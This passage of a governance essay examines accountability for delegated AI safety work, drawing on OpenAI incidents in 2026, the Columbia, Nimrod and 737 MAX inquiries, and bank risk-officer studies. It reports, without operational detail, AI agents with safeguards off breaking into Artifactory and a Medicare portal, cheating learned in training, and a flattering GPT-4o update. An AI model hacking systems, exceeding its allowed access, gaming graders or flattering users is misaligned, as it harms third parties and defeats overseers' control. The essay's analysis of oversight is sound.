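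OpenAI also had a warning before the attack. The discovery on 5 July that someone had taken control of Artifactory showed that the existing system couldn't be relied on, as the rats in the Philadelphia warehouse had shown at John Park's supermarket chain. OpenAI resumed its tests two days later with a rebuilt copy, and the agents found a different flaw. Under the proposed Hawley–Murphy bill, these events could help show that OpenAI had reason to know what its agents could do.

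If OpenAI had instead hired a contractor to run the tests on the contractor's own computers, the contractor would have been responsible for the sandbox and for reporting anything strange. The contract could also have made it pay for any damage. OpenAI would still have chosen the contractor, supplied the model and decided which of the model's safeguards to switch off. It would also have agreed to the price and the deadline, which might have tempted the contractor to cut corners. An executive could reasonably leave the design of the sandbox to the contractor, but she would have to ask whether anyone had tested it with a model this capable.

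Hiring a contractor might slow warnings. News of the message board failed to reach the right leaders even within one company, and a contractor's staff would also have to decide whether to tell a customer about an embarrassing fault. A contractor that earned most of its income from that customer might hesitate to stop the test.

The arrangement could still reduce the risk. A specialist firm may build better sandboxes than an AI company, and it has no model of its own to launch. But an executive who gives such a firm a dangerous model remains accountable for the decision, just as she would if she gave the model to her own staff.

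### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the breach minor, but he was deeply disappointed by how long OpenAI took to report it.

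Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay in reporting the breach from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of old tests and training runs. The team took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It wrote to an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

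The delay in the first 54 days was mostly a failure to detect the breach. The next 29 days are harder to defend, because people at OpenAI knew about the breach and could have told Australia. No law seems to have required them to. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that such notifications were at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

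During that time Altman met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister. The government received formal notice of the breach about a week after the meeting, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It isn't known whether Altman had heard about the breach when they met. If he had, he missed an easy chance to mention it; otherwise, he still didn't know about a break-in at a foreign government's website about three weeks after his security team recorded it.

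Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He began with an apology and said, "Our response here was not good enough." He told the hearing that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information, and would now notify them immediately. It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches.

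Of all OpenAI's explanations, Kwon's came closest to accountability in Bovens's sense, because a named executive answered questions from people outside the company. But his job is strategy, so he may not have made the decisions he was explaining. Altman had declined to appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* notes that Altman's presence would have attracted more coverage, but takes Kwon's seniority as a sign that OpenAI was serious about repairing the relationship.

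In November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review of the breach. His government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require AI companies to report such incidents and would create a regulator able to impose significant penalties. It is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

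Burke's remark resembles the reasoning behind Park's conviction. But the Australian proposals seem aimed mainly at companies, so a chief executive might face no penalty herself. The review also recommended a reporting deadline, and companies that meet it can expect some protection from penalties. That would give them a reason to send an early, incomplete warning, which OpenAI failed to do in August.

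None of this is likely to affect OpenAI's liability for the Medicare breach. The Australian Federal Police hadn't opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics reports that the company isn't expected to face consequences.

### The missing names

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Hugging Face, July 2026 | Medicare portal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned the safeguard that failed? | No known owner; the launch review had no test for flattery | Several teams had a part; OpenAI hasn't named an owner | Not disclosed |
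| Who received a warning? | Whoever made the launch decision, from expert testers | On-call staff, from a monitoring tool; senior executives, according to two employees | No earlier warning known; the security team found the breach afterwards |
| Who explained it in public? | Altman briefly, and the company in a review | The company in a technical report, and later Chen | Kwon |
| Whom or what did OpenAI blame? | A combination of training changes, and its own decision to launch | Impossible tasks, cheating learned in training, and software flaws | An accident during testing, and its own slow response |
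| What happened to anyone senior? | No penalty announced | No penalty announced | No penalty announced |

OpenAI has been fairly willing to admit mistakes, and it explained more in 2026 than in 2025. But it hasn't identified who approved the GPT-4o launch, who restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, or who let 29 days pass before contacting Australia.

There is a good argument for saying "we". If OpenAI had named its on-call staff, strangers would have blamed them for a failure their managers had helped cause, and their colleagues might have become less willing to write down doubts. The argument is much weaker for executives, because answering for such decisions is part of their job.

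OpenAI may also have penalised somebody privately, for example by cutting an executive's bonus. That could make the executive more careful, but outsiders couldn't judge whether the company had penalised the right person.

In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents, Axios reported. Investigators could learn from those documents who heard about the message board in May and who approved the restart in July.

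## What did three disasters show about delegated safety?

Outsiders still don't know who restarted OpenAI's hacking tests on 7 July. Official inquiries into three aviation and spaceflight disasters could answer similar questions because they had much better access to documents and witnesses. The US space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air in 2006, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. In each case, leaders had delegated a safety check that then failed.

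### Columbia

As Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

NASA headquarters set general safety policy and left each programme to organise its own safety work. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's centres. Its budget therefore affected how much checking it got, and the checkers' jobs depended on the programme they were checking. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and ran a pre-launch review that covered the official's own work. NASA also relied heavily on contractors and had cut the number of mandatory inspection points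 by more than half.

Engineers who had seen the foam strike on video asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers refused, because they had already decided any damage was only a maintenance problem. The engineers then had to prove the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The board thought managers should instead have demanded proof that the shuttle was safe.

The engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Boeing, a contractor, had recently moved this work from California to Houston, and nobody asked the California team for help. A risk assessment had predicted that the move would make missions more dangerous because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate.

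The engineers' first briefing took 40 minutes. By the time their findings reached the mission managers, they had become a three-minute item. One slide mentioned the difference in size only at the bottom, under a title suggesting that the model was cautious. Emails from other worried engineers never reached those managers.

The board didn't want to blame only the people closest to the failure, because an organisation that replaces or retrains them may wrongly believe it has solved the problem. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* explains that the board also blamed budget and schedule pressures from the White House, Congress and NASA headquarters. NASA reassigned several shuttle managers, including Linda Ham, who had chaired the mission's management team, but nobody faced criminal charges.

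NASA had heard much of this before. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent safety office. NASA created one at headquarters but gave its head no direct authority over safety work elsewhere, and programmes continued to fund many of the safety staff. Government auditors criticised this funding arrangement in 1990. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed for a launch, which would have let it stop any flight.

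The Columbia board called for an independent technical authority with complete control over requirements and any waivers to them, according to a summary carried by Spaceflight Now. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy a shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. It had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters, according to journalist Graham Warwick.

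NASA then gave its chief engineer independent technical authority. In 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until NASA fixed another foam problem. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them and publicly explained why. Discovery returned safely. The specialists had no veto, but everyone knew who had objected and who had accepted the risk.

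### Nimrod XV230

Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot pipe. The design flaws behind the fire dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

The Ministry of Defence had already commissioned a safety case for the Nimrod, like those OpenAI now wants for frontier training runs. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

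Responsibility for the aircraft's safety and the work on the safety case passed through many hands. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* and the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* identify many of the people involved:

1. In April 1999 the Defence Secretary gave General Sir Sam Cowan, the Chief of Defence Logistics, authority over the safety of military aircraft. Cowan could delegate it, but had to control or report any practice that might compromise safety.
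2. Cowan delegated this authority to a director general, while keeping lead responsibility himself. The ministry later removed that tier from the chain.
3. Group Captain George Baber led the Nimrod project team. He told the review that he had felt "abandoned" once the tier above him disappeared.
4. Wing Commander Michael Eagles, a senior member of the team, was supposed to manage the safety case.
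5. Eagles delegated it "wholesale" to Frank Walsh, a civilian safety manager without enough experience or competence for the job.
6. BAE Systems, a defence contractor, did the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, it deliberately didn't tell the project team how much remained undone.
7. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved BAE's work without reading any of its reports.
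8. The project team accepted the work, assessed the remaining hazards itself and classified the fire hazard as "tolerable".

Almost everyone could point to somebody else's work: Walsh to a large contractor, the contractor to a customer who accepted its reports, and the project team to an independent adviser's approval. That approval did harm because it gave the team a reason not to check for itself. Haddon-Cave wrote that the team had "outsourced its thinking". *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* adds in its executive summary that many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

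There had been earlier warnings. In 1998 an airworthiness review found that the Nimrod force had too few people and too few working aircraft for its duties. At a meeting about the review, officials dismissed these concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". In 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name: three at BAE, two at QinetiQ, three on the project team, and two Chiefs of Defence Logistics. He didn't expect the two chiefs to have found the fire hazard. He criticised one of them, Cowan, for setting a target to cut costs by 20% in five years without assessing how it might affect safety. By mid-2002 Cowan's organisation had launched more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives.

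Cowan's successor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, inherited the target and told the review that he had "no idea" whether it was achievable. He said he wasn't fully qualified for the post but felt he had to "salute smartly and get on with it". Haddon-Cave accepted that Pledger had inherited a bad situation, but criticised him for not questioning the target's pace, even as the programme fell behind and Britain prepared to invade Iraq.

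An AI executive who sets a launch date is in a position like Cowan's, because she can ask how the date will affect testing. Haddon-Cave also thought the cuts partly explained the failures of Baber and Eagles but did not excuse them, a view similar to Admiral Rickover's.

The personal consequences were modest. By the time the review came out, Baber had risen to air commodore and Eagles was still serving in the Royal Air Force. None of the ten is known to have faced trial. BAE said the cause of the accident would "never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ promised to learn from the review.

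The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, according to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014). The authority, an independent regulator for military flying, began work in April 2010, and the armed forces later made named individuals, called "duty holders", accountable for risks to life. Haddon-Cave also wanted the ministry to bring safety cases back in-house. The government rejected his proposal to rename them "risk cases", which was meant to discourage people from assuming at the outset that an aircraft was safe.

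### Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. In 2009, Boeing adopted a system in which it chose these employees and they reported to its managers, whereas their predecessors had dealt more directly with the FAA. About 1,500 Boeing employees took part, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people.

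Some of these employees were under pressure. The House Transportation Committee's final report on the MAX, published in September 2020, describes a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep pilot training short, since it had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of up to $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

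In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. According to the committee, at least four of the employees who represented the FAA at Boeing knew this, but none told the agency. Boeing later made MCAS more powerful, and key FAA staff didn't fully understand the change.

In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, concluded that extensive delegation didn't compromise safety if the FAA was sufficiently involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. An executive who relies on a safety team's summary is in a similar position.

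The House committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, its management's lack of openness and weak oversight by the FAA. Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX. In 2016 he had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Later that year he discovered in a simulator that MCAS operated at lower speeds than he had told the agency, and he wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Prosecutors accused him of fraud for hiding what he had learned.

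Forkner's lawyers called him a scapegoat and argued that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the change. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours. The verdict means prosecutors didn't prove fraud, and it doesn't settle who was to blame for the crashes. Forkner hadn't designed MCAS or set the aircraft's schedule, so even a conviction would have explained only a small part of the failure.

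In 2021, Boeing agreed with prosecutors to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines and the victims' families. The agreement included a statement that senior management hadn't facilitated the misconduct. Prosecutors later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. Prosecutors then negotiated another settlement, and the judge dismissed the criminal case in November 2025.

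Boeing removed the head of its commercial aircraft division in October 2019 and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, that December. Muilenburg left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits but no severance pay. In 2022, he paid a $1 million penalty to settle civil claims that he had misled investors about the MAX's safety. He neither admitted nor denied the claims, which were separate from the shareholders' suit against Boeing's directors.

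In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who certify airliners on its behalf, and made it illegal for their supervisors to interfere with that work. Boeing's board had already set up a safety committee. The company's habits were slower to change. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight because workers hadn't refitted its bolts. The next month, an expert review ordered by Congress reported a gap between what Boeing's senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced.

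### Similar failures, different blame

At NASA and Boeing, the people who checked the work depended on the managers whose plans they might delay. Nimrod's independent adviser came from another company but still didn't read the reports. Independence protects checkers from pressure, but it can't make them competent or careful.

The three cases also call for different remedies. NASA's engineers had a specific worry during the mission, so a direct channel to senior managers might have helped. On the Nimrod project, the fire hazard was already listed, and someone competent needed to examine it. Boeing's employees had information that the FAA lacked, so the FAA needed to see the test results for itself. An AI company that copies only one of these remedies may leave the other problems in place.

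Past success misled people in all three organisations. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, the Nimrod had flown for 30, and the MAX was a new version of an aircraft with a long record. An AI company could make the same mistake after only a few months if it treats the safe release of its last model as evidence that a more capable one is safe.

The punishments varied far more than the failures:

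| | People closest to the work | Managers | Top leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | No known penalty | Several moved to other jobs | The board criticised earlier decisions at headquarters, in Congress and at the White House |
| Nimrod XV230 | Named and criticised | Named and criticised; two officers still serving in 2009 | Two logistics chiefs named, after they had left the post |
| 737 MAX | One pilot charged and acquitted | Head of commercial aircraft removed | Chief executive removed; $1 million civil penalty |

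Much of this variation came from the investigators' different aims. The Columbia board wanted to change an organisation, Haddon-Cave also wanted to identify who had failed in their duties, and the prosecutors needed evidence of a crime. Prosecutors look for a false statement by a particular person, and a specialist who writes to the regulator is more likely to have made one than an executive who sets a deadline. An AI company's head of testing could face the same problem if she signs the documents sent to the authorities.

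### How far this applies to AI companies

AI hazards are less well understood than fuel leaks or damaged wings. The Columbia board could test what foam does to a wing by firing foam at one, but OpenAI and METR disagreed about the purpose of the Hugging Face attack even after investigating it. This makes it harder to say which check would have prevented an AI incident, so an executive can more easily argue that nobody could have known.

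That argument is weaker when the failure was an ordinary one. People can read a report before approving it, or tell the right manager about an alert, without a theory of machine intelligence. At OpenAI, news of the agents' message board didn't reach the right leaders, much as the engineers' emails at NASA didn't reach theirs.

AI products also change much faster. By the time a four-year safety case like the Nimrod's was finished, customers would have stopped using the model it described. An AI company has to renew its evidence with each important change, and a busy team may be tempted to copy most of the last report. But a company can sometimes undo its mistake quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o four days after releasing it, whereas NASA couldn't replace Columbia's wing in orbit.

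Rapid reorganisation is another similarity. Since 2000, British nuclear sites have had to assess how a change in their organisation or resources might affect safety before making it. The military had no such rule until 2006, but Haddon-Cave thought responsible leaders should have made the assessment anyway. An AI company could easily adopt this practice. OpenAI isn't known to have published such an assessment before it moved its safety teams under research in July 2026.

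The Boeing case applies less directly to AI companies, because the FAA had a legal power to delegate, whereas no regulator in the United States or the European Union has to approve a frontier model before its release. The FAA could also take back some of that power, and in 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft. If lawmakers create an approval system for frontier models, the FAA's experience suggests the regulator will need enough experts of its own to question what the companies tell it.

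AI companies haven't yet faced an inquiry with access comparable to the Columbia board's. The board investigated for seven months, while researchers from METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI's offices.

### What accident inquiries can't show

An inquiry's choice of starting point can also affect who gets the blame. An undated website, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, claims that the Nimrod failings began in the mid-1980s and that Haddon-Cave's starting point of 1998 unfairly shifted the blame to people who served afterwards. The claim is unverified, and Haddon-Cave did trace the design flaws back to 1969. But all ten people he criticised by name had worked on the safety case or run defence logistics between 1999 and 2005.

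Investigators also know which warning turned out to matter. Shuttle managers had thousands of critical items to consider, and if a different one had failed, its waiver would have looked just as damning afterwards. The managers deserve some sympathy for that, but not for refusing to look at the wing once engineers had identified a particular danger.

A more serious limitation is that inquiries study organisations that have had accidents. Suppose ten of 1,000 risky projects end in disaster, and investigators find severe cost pressure in nine of those ten. If 90% of the safe projects had the same pressure, then 1% of projects failed with or without it, so it made no difference. If only 10% of the safe projects had it, projects under pressure failed about 74 times as often as the others. The investigators' findings would be the same in both cases.

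Delegated safety work that doesn't end in disaster attracts less study. NASA flew 87 shuttle missions between the losses of Challenger and Columbia, despite many of the weaknesses that the board criticised. The FAA has delegated work on aircraft with good safety records. These successes make it hard to calculate how much the arrangements increased the risk, but they don't prove that the arrangements were sound, because a dangerous practice can go years without causing an accident.

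The Columbia board partly addressed this by comparing NASA with three organisations that had good records. One was the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Another was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with these checks, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

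That comparison is useful but not conclusive. Air Force and commercial rockets may have differed in design, age or budget, and the board chose its examples because they were successful. It didn't look for organisations that had independent safety staff and still had accidents. The Nimrod project later showed that this was possible.

AI companies could produce better evidence by keeping records of ordinary release decisions, including what the safety staff objected to, who made the decision and what happened afterwards. The records would cover OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, as well as every release that testers had doubts about but that caused no trouble.

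## Should a safety team sit inside research or apart from it?

NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their budgets and jobs, and the board that investigated the Columbia accident wanted to separate them from the programme. OpenAI did the opposite in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under a research executive. Safety staff who work closely with the builders learn more and can fix more, but they find it harder to object.

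### The case for working inside research

According to The Next Web's summary of his reasoning, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wanted safety staff to influence models from the start instead of acting as a final checkpoint before launch. For example, a grader might give full marks to a model that cheats. A safety researcher who works with the training team might notice this in the first week and correct the grader quickly. A separate team might not see the model until training ends, when the behaviour is hard to remove. The company would then have to retrain the model at great cost or add a filter that hides part of the problem.

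Embedded staff also hear things that never reach a written report, such as which results surprised the researchers and which tests they skipped. Each handover to another team can lose some of this information. Putting safety and research under one manager means fewer handovers, which matters more as release cycles get shorter.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) gives this argument some support. It advises organisations to take responsibility for the risks they have the best information about and are most able to reduce. This advice is for companies in a supply chain, but the same reasoning would give the people who train a model much of the responsibility for its safety.

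### The case for working apart

The main argument for separation is that a research manager controls the deadlines, pay and promotions of everyone under him. Suppose he has promised a model by October, and a tester wants another month to investigate a strange result. Even if he never threatens her, she is under pressure not to delay the launch, because he decides her bonus and her colleagues have worked towards it for a year.

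The pressure can also affect how people read the evidence. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI points out that the people who develop a model often test it too, and may play down a worrying result without realising it. He is referring to tests during training, and a different team may test the model again before release. He expects a similar bias when a safety framework requires a pause unless the safeguards are adequate. Because a pause would be extremely expensive, the people involved have a strong incentive to judge the safeguards adequate.

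A separate team avoids some of this pressure but sees less. Suppose embedded staff notice 90% of serious faults but press hard enough to get a fix in only 60% of those cases, while a separate team notices 60% of the faults and gets 90% of those fixed. Either team alone would get 54% of the faults fixed (0.9 × 0.6). Both teams, working independently, would get about 79% fixed (1 − 0.46²).

These numbers are invented, and the second team would add less if it missed the same faults as the first. But the example shows why a company might want both kinds of team.

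### The three lines model

Many companies already combine builders and independent checkers through the three lines model. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, explains how an AI company could use it. The board delegates work to managers and oversees the auditors who check it. Below the board, people have one of three jobs:

1. **Builders** provide the product and manage the risks they create. In an AI company they include the pre-training, post-training and product teams, and the engineers who build filters and monitors. The executive in charge of research or products has ultimate responsibility for this work.
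2. **Challengers** help the builders with specialist advice, but also monitor their work and question it. Schuett gives this job to risk managers and to legal and compliance staff, with a chief risk officer accountable for the process. At OpenAI, the capability testers and the Safety Advisory Group do much of it.
3. **Internal auditors** check whether the builders and challengers are doing their jobs well, and report to the board. They belong to the company but not to its management.

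The people who build the product and the people who challenge their work both report to management, so even a separate safety team eventually answers to an executive who also wants to sell the product. Managers report to the board, and a chief risk officer may have direct access to the board's risk committee, but only the third group, the internal auditors, is independent of management. Outside auditors and regulators can add further checks.

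Schuett was reluctant to make technical safety teams into challengers. He thought they rarely saw risk management as their job, and that new AI risk teams could leave people unsure who was responsible. The first reason has weakened since 2022, because safety frameworks now give such teams formal duties to assess risk. The second still applies, especially in a company that often reorganises.

The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in which 75% said their organisation followed it, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that challengers often lack the skill to question builders, or sit too close to the people making the profits. Challengers may also not realise that they see only what the builders choose to show them. Critics also say that when several people are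 in charge, each can assume that somebody else has dealt with a problem.

Schuett thinks the model can still work if a company sets it up well. That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to test, because supporters can blame any failure on poor setup.

### When one team builds and judges

Some safety teams are both builders and challengers. They design the reward systems that shape how a model behaves, and they also test the finished model. Before he left OpenAI, Johannes Heidecke led work on aligning models, on reward systems and on tests for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web. If a test had shown that the rewards taught a model to deceive, Heidecke would have been judging his own department's work.

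Nothing suggests that he judged it leniently, but a manager in that position has to choose between defending the people who built the safeguard and supporting the people who found its fault. The same conflict arises on a smaller scale when the engineers who build a filter also write the report on how well it works.

Schuett classes legal teams as builders if they are responsible for making the company comply with the law, and as challengers if they only give support and have no power to decide. Applying this rule to safety is awkward because the more power a company gives its challengers, the less they count as challengers.

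Members of a safety team whose only power is to stop a release have no product of their own to defend, but they still have past approvals to defend. Someone who approved a filter last year has a reason to doubt new evidence that it fails. An auditor who had no part in the approval could judge that evidence more fairly.

A large company could solve much of the problem by having one team build the filter and another try to break it and write the assessment. The teams could share tools and talk every day, as long as a different manager sets each team's pay. In a smaller company, staff who built the safeguards for one model could assess the safeguards for another.

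### What internal auditors would add

The chief risk officer tells the board how much risk the company is taking, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. Suppose directors hear that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. An auditor might discover that the testers had removed the hardest requests because they were difficult to score. Most directors work part-time and probably wouldn't discover this themselves.

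Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to learn whether a company takes its safety framework seriously or only meets the formal requirements. They could also ask how it chose which dangers to test for. He would let employees bring auditors concerns they don't dare raise with a manager, although he admits this isn't a usual task for internal auditors.

Schuett also notes that internal audit slows decisions and may annoy the executives and researchers whose work the auditors examine. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and improvements before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors might have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He considers such a delay good for society and possibly for the company, though an executive racing a competitor may disagree.

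Senior managers can also informally influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them, so Schuett wants outside assessors as well. The results also depend on the auditors' expertise, and few people know both auditing and AI. An auditor without that knowledge can confirm that a test took place but can't judge whether it was a good one.

Schuett notes that auditors need extra time and staff to adapt to reorganisations. For example, an auditor who began examining OpenAI's safety systems in June 2026 would have had to start again with a new interim head in July.

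The evidence that internal audit reduces risk is limited. In his paper on the three lines, Schuett describes a study that surveyed 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. That is encouraging, but a manager may feel safer after an audit even if nothing has changed.

In 2024 Schuett believed that no frontier AI developer had an internal audit function, though he had noted earlier that large technology companies had general audit departments. Since then, the EU's code of practice and the White House accord have called for similar checks.

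### Four places to put a safety team

Where a safety team sits usually affects who pays for its work and who can end it, though it doesn't completely determine the team's powers. The table shows the likely result of four arrangements if the company makes no special rules.

| Arrangement | Who sets its budget | Who can dismiss its head | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff embedded in research teams | Each team's leader | It has no separate head; each leader manages the safety staff | One team's daily work, but little of anyone else's | A faulty task or grader, if the leader agrees |
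| Separate team under the head of research | The head of research | The head of research | Most training runs and early results, but less about product plans | A training run, if the head of research agrees |
| Separate team under the chief executive | The chief executive | The chief executive | Launch plans and finished models, but only some of the training | A launch, if the chief executive agrees |
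| Risk officer with a direct line to the board | The chief executive, with the board able to object | The chief executive, ideally only with the board's consent | Reports from every team, but little of the work itself | Nothing alone, but the board can reverse a decision |

When safety staff and builders disagree, the first person who can settle it is the lowest manager in charge of both. For embedded staff, that manager has a deadline for the same model. A head of research can compare several models and understands the technical argument, but is judged mainly by how capable those models are. A chief executive can change the launch date but has investors to satisfy. Directors are further from the daily pressure but know the least about the work.

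OpenAI seems to have moved decisions about safety down the company in 2026. Altman reportedly gave up direct oversight of safety in March. Since July, Mia Glaese has been in charge of both the alignment researchers and the safety testers, so a dispute between them would go to her first. She would probably understand it better than Altman, but she also has more of her own work at stake.

A company can change these results without moving staff between teams. It could keep safety researchers in the training teams but let a separate head of safety set their pay and promotions. It could also give a risk officer direct access to the training runs, so she doesn't have to rely on reports. These rules may matter more than the organisation chart, but outsiders are less likely to see them.

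### What happened at banks

Banks provide the best evidence on whether independent risk staff make a difference, because many appointed chief risk officers at different times and bank losses are easy to measure. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012), published in *The Journal of Finance* in 2013, covers 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

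They built an index of each bank's risk management from six facts: whether it had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, whether an independent member of the board's risk committee had financial experience, and whether that committee met more often than average. Banks commonly had a risk officer, but the officer seldom had high standing and was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly observations.

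Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's risk of large losses by the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year. Across banks, this fall averaged 4.7%. After they allowed for differences such as size and profits, a bank one standard deviation higher on the risk management index had a fall of about 4.4%. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the same increase in the index was associated with a fall of about 4.1%. Banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it.

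Strong risk officers may not have caused these results. A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also pay its risk officer well. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a permanently cautious culture, but not the effect of a change in attitude. After a frightening loss, for example, a bank might cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes couldn't explain the whole relationship, though they admit the two explanations are very hard to separate.

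They also found that banks with large losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in later years than other banks did, and didn't improve it any faster. A serious incident may therefore not be enough to make an AI company strengthen its safety team.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave researchers a better way to test cause and effect. The Act and its rules required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and the committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied.

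Risk fell in both groups after the law passed, and the new committees made no clear difference. Banks that had to appoint a risk officer became riskier relative to the others, by 23% of the typical bank's risk. But there were only four such banks, and the result disappeared when the researchers excluded the crisis years of 2008 and 2009.

The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* by Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, again found no evidence that either requirement affected risk. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, their 2023 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarises 120 versions of the test. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, rose significantly in 14% and didn't change significantly in the rest.

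Both studies can be right. Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how much standing a risk officer had, while Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured what happened when the law forced a bank to create the post. A bank that doesn't want a risk officer can hire one and ignore her. Similarly, an AI company that creates a separate safety team only to satisfy a regulator may not become any safer.

Neither study tested where the risk officer should sit. Ellul and Yerramilli's index doesn't include whom the officer reports to, and Balasubramanyan and colleagues couldn't determine it from the banks' public documents. The latter cite a 2012 study by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, who found that in 2007 and 2008 bank shares performed better where the risk officer reported to the board. That supports reporting to the board, but it is one study of shareholders' returns during an unusual crisis.

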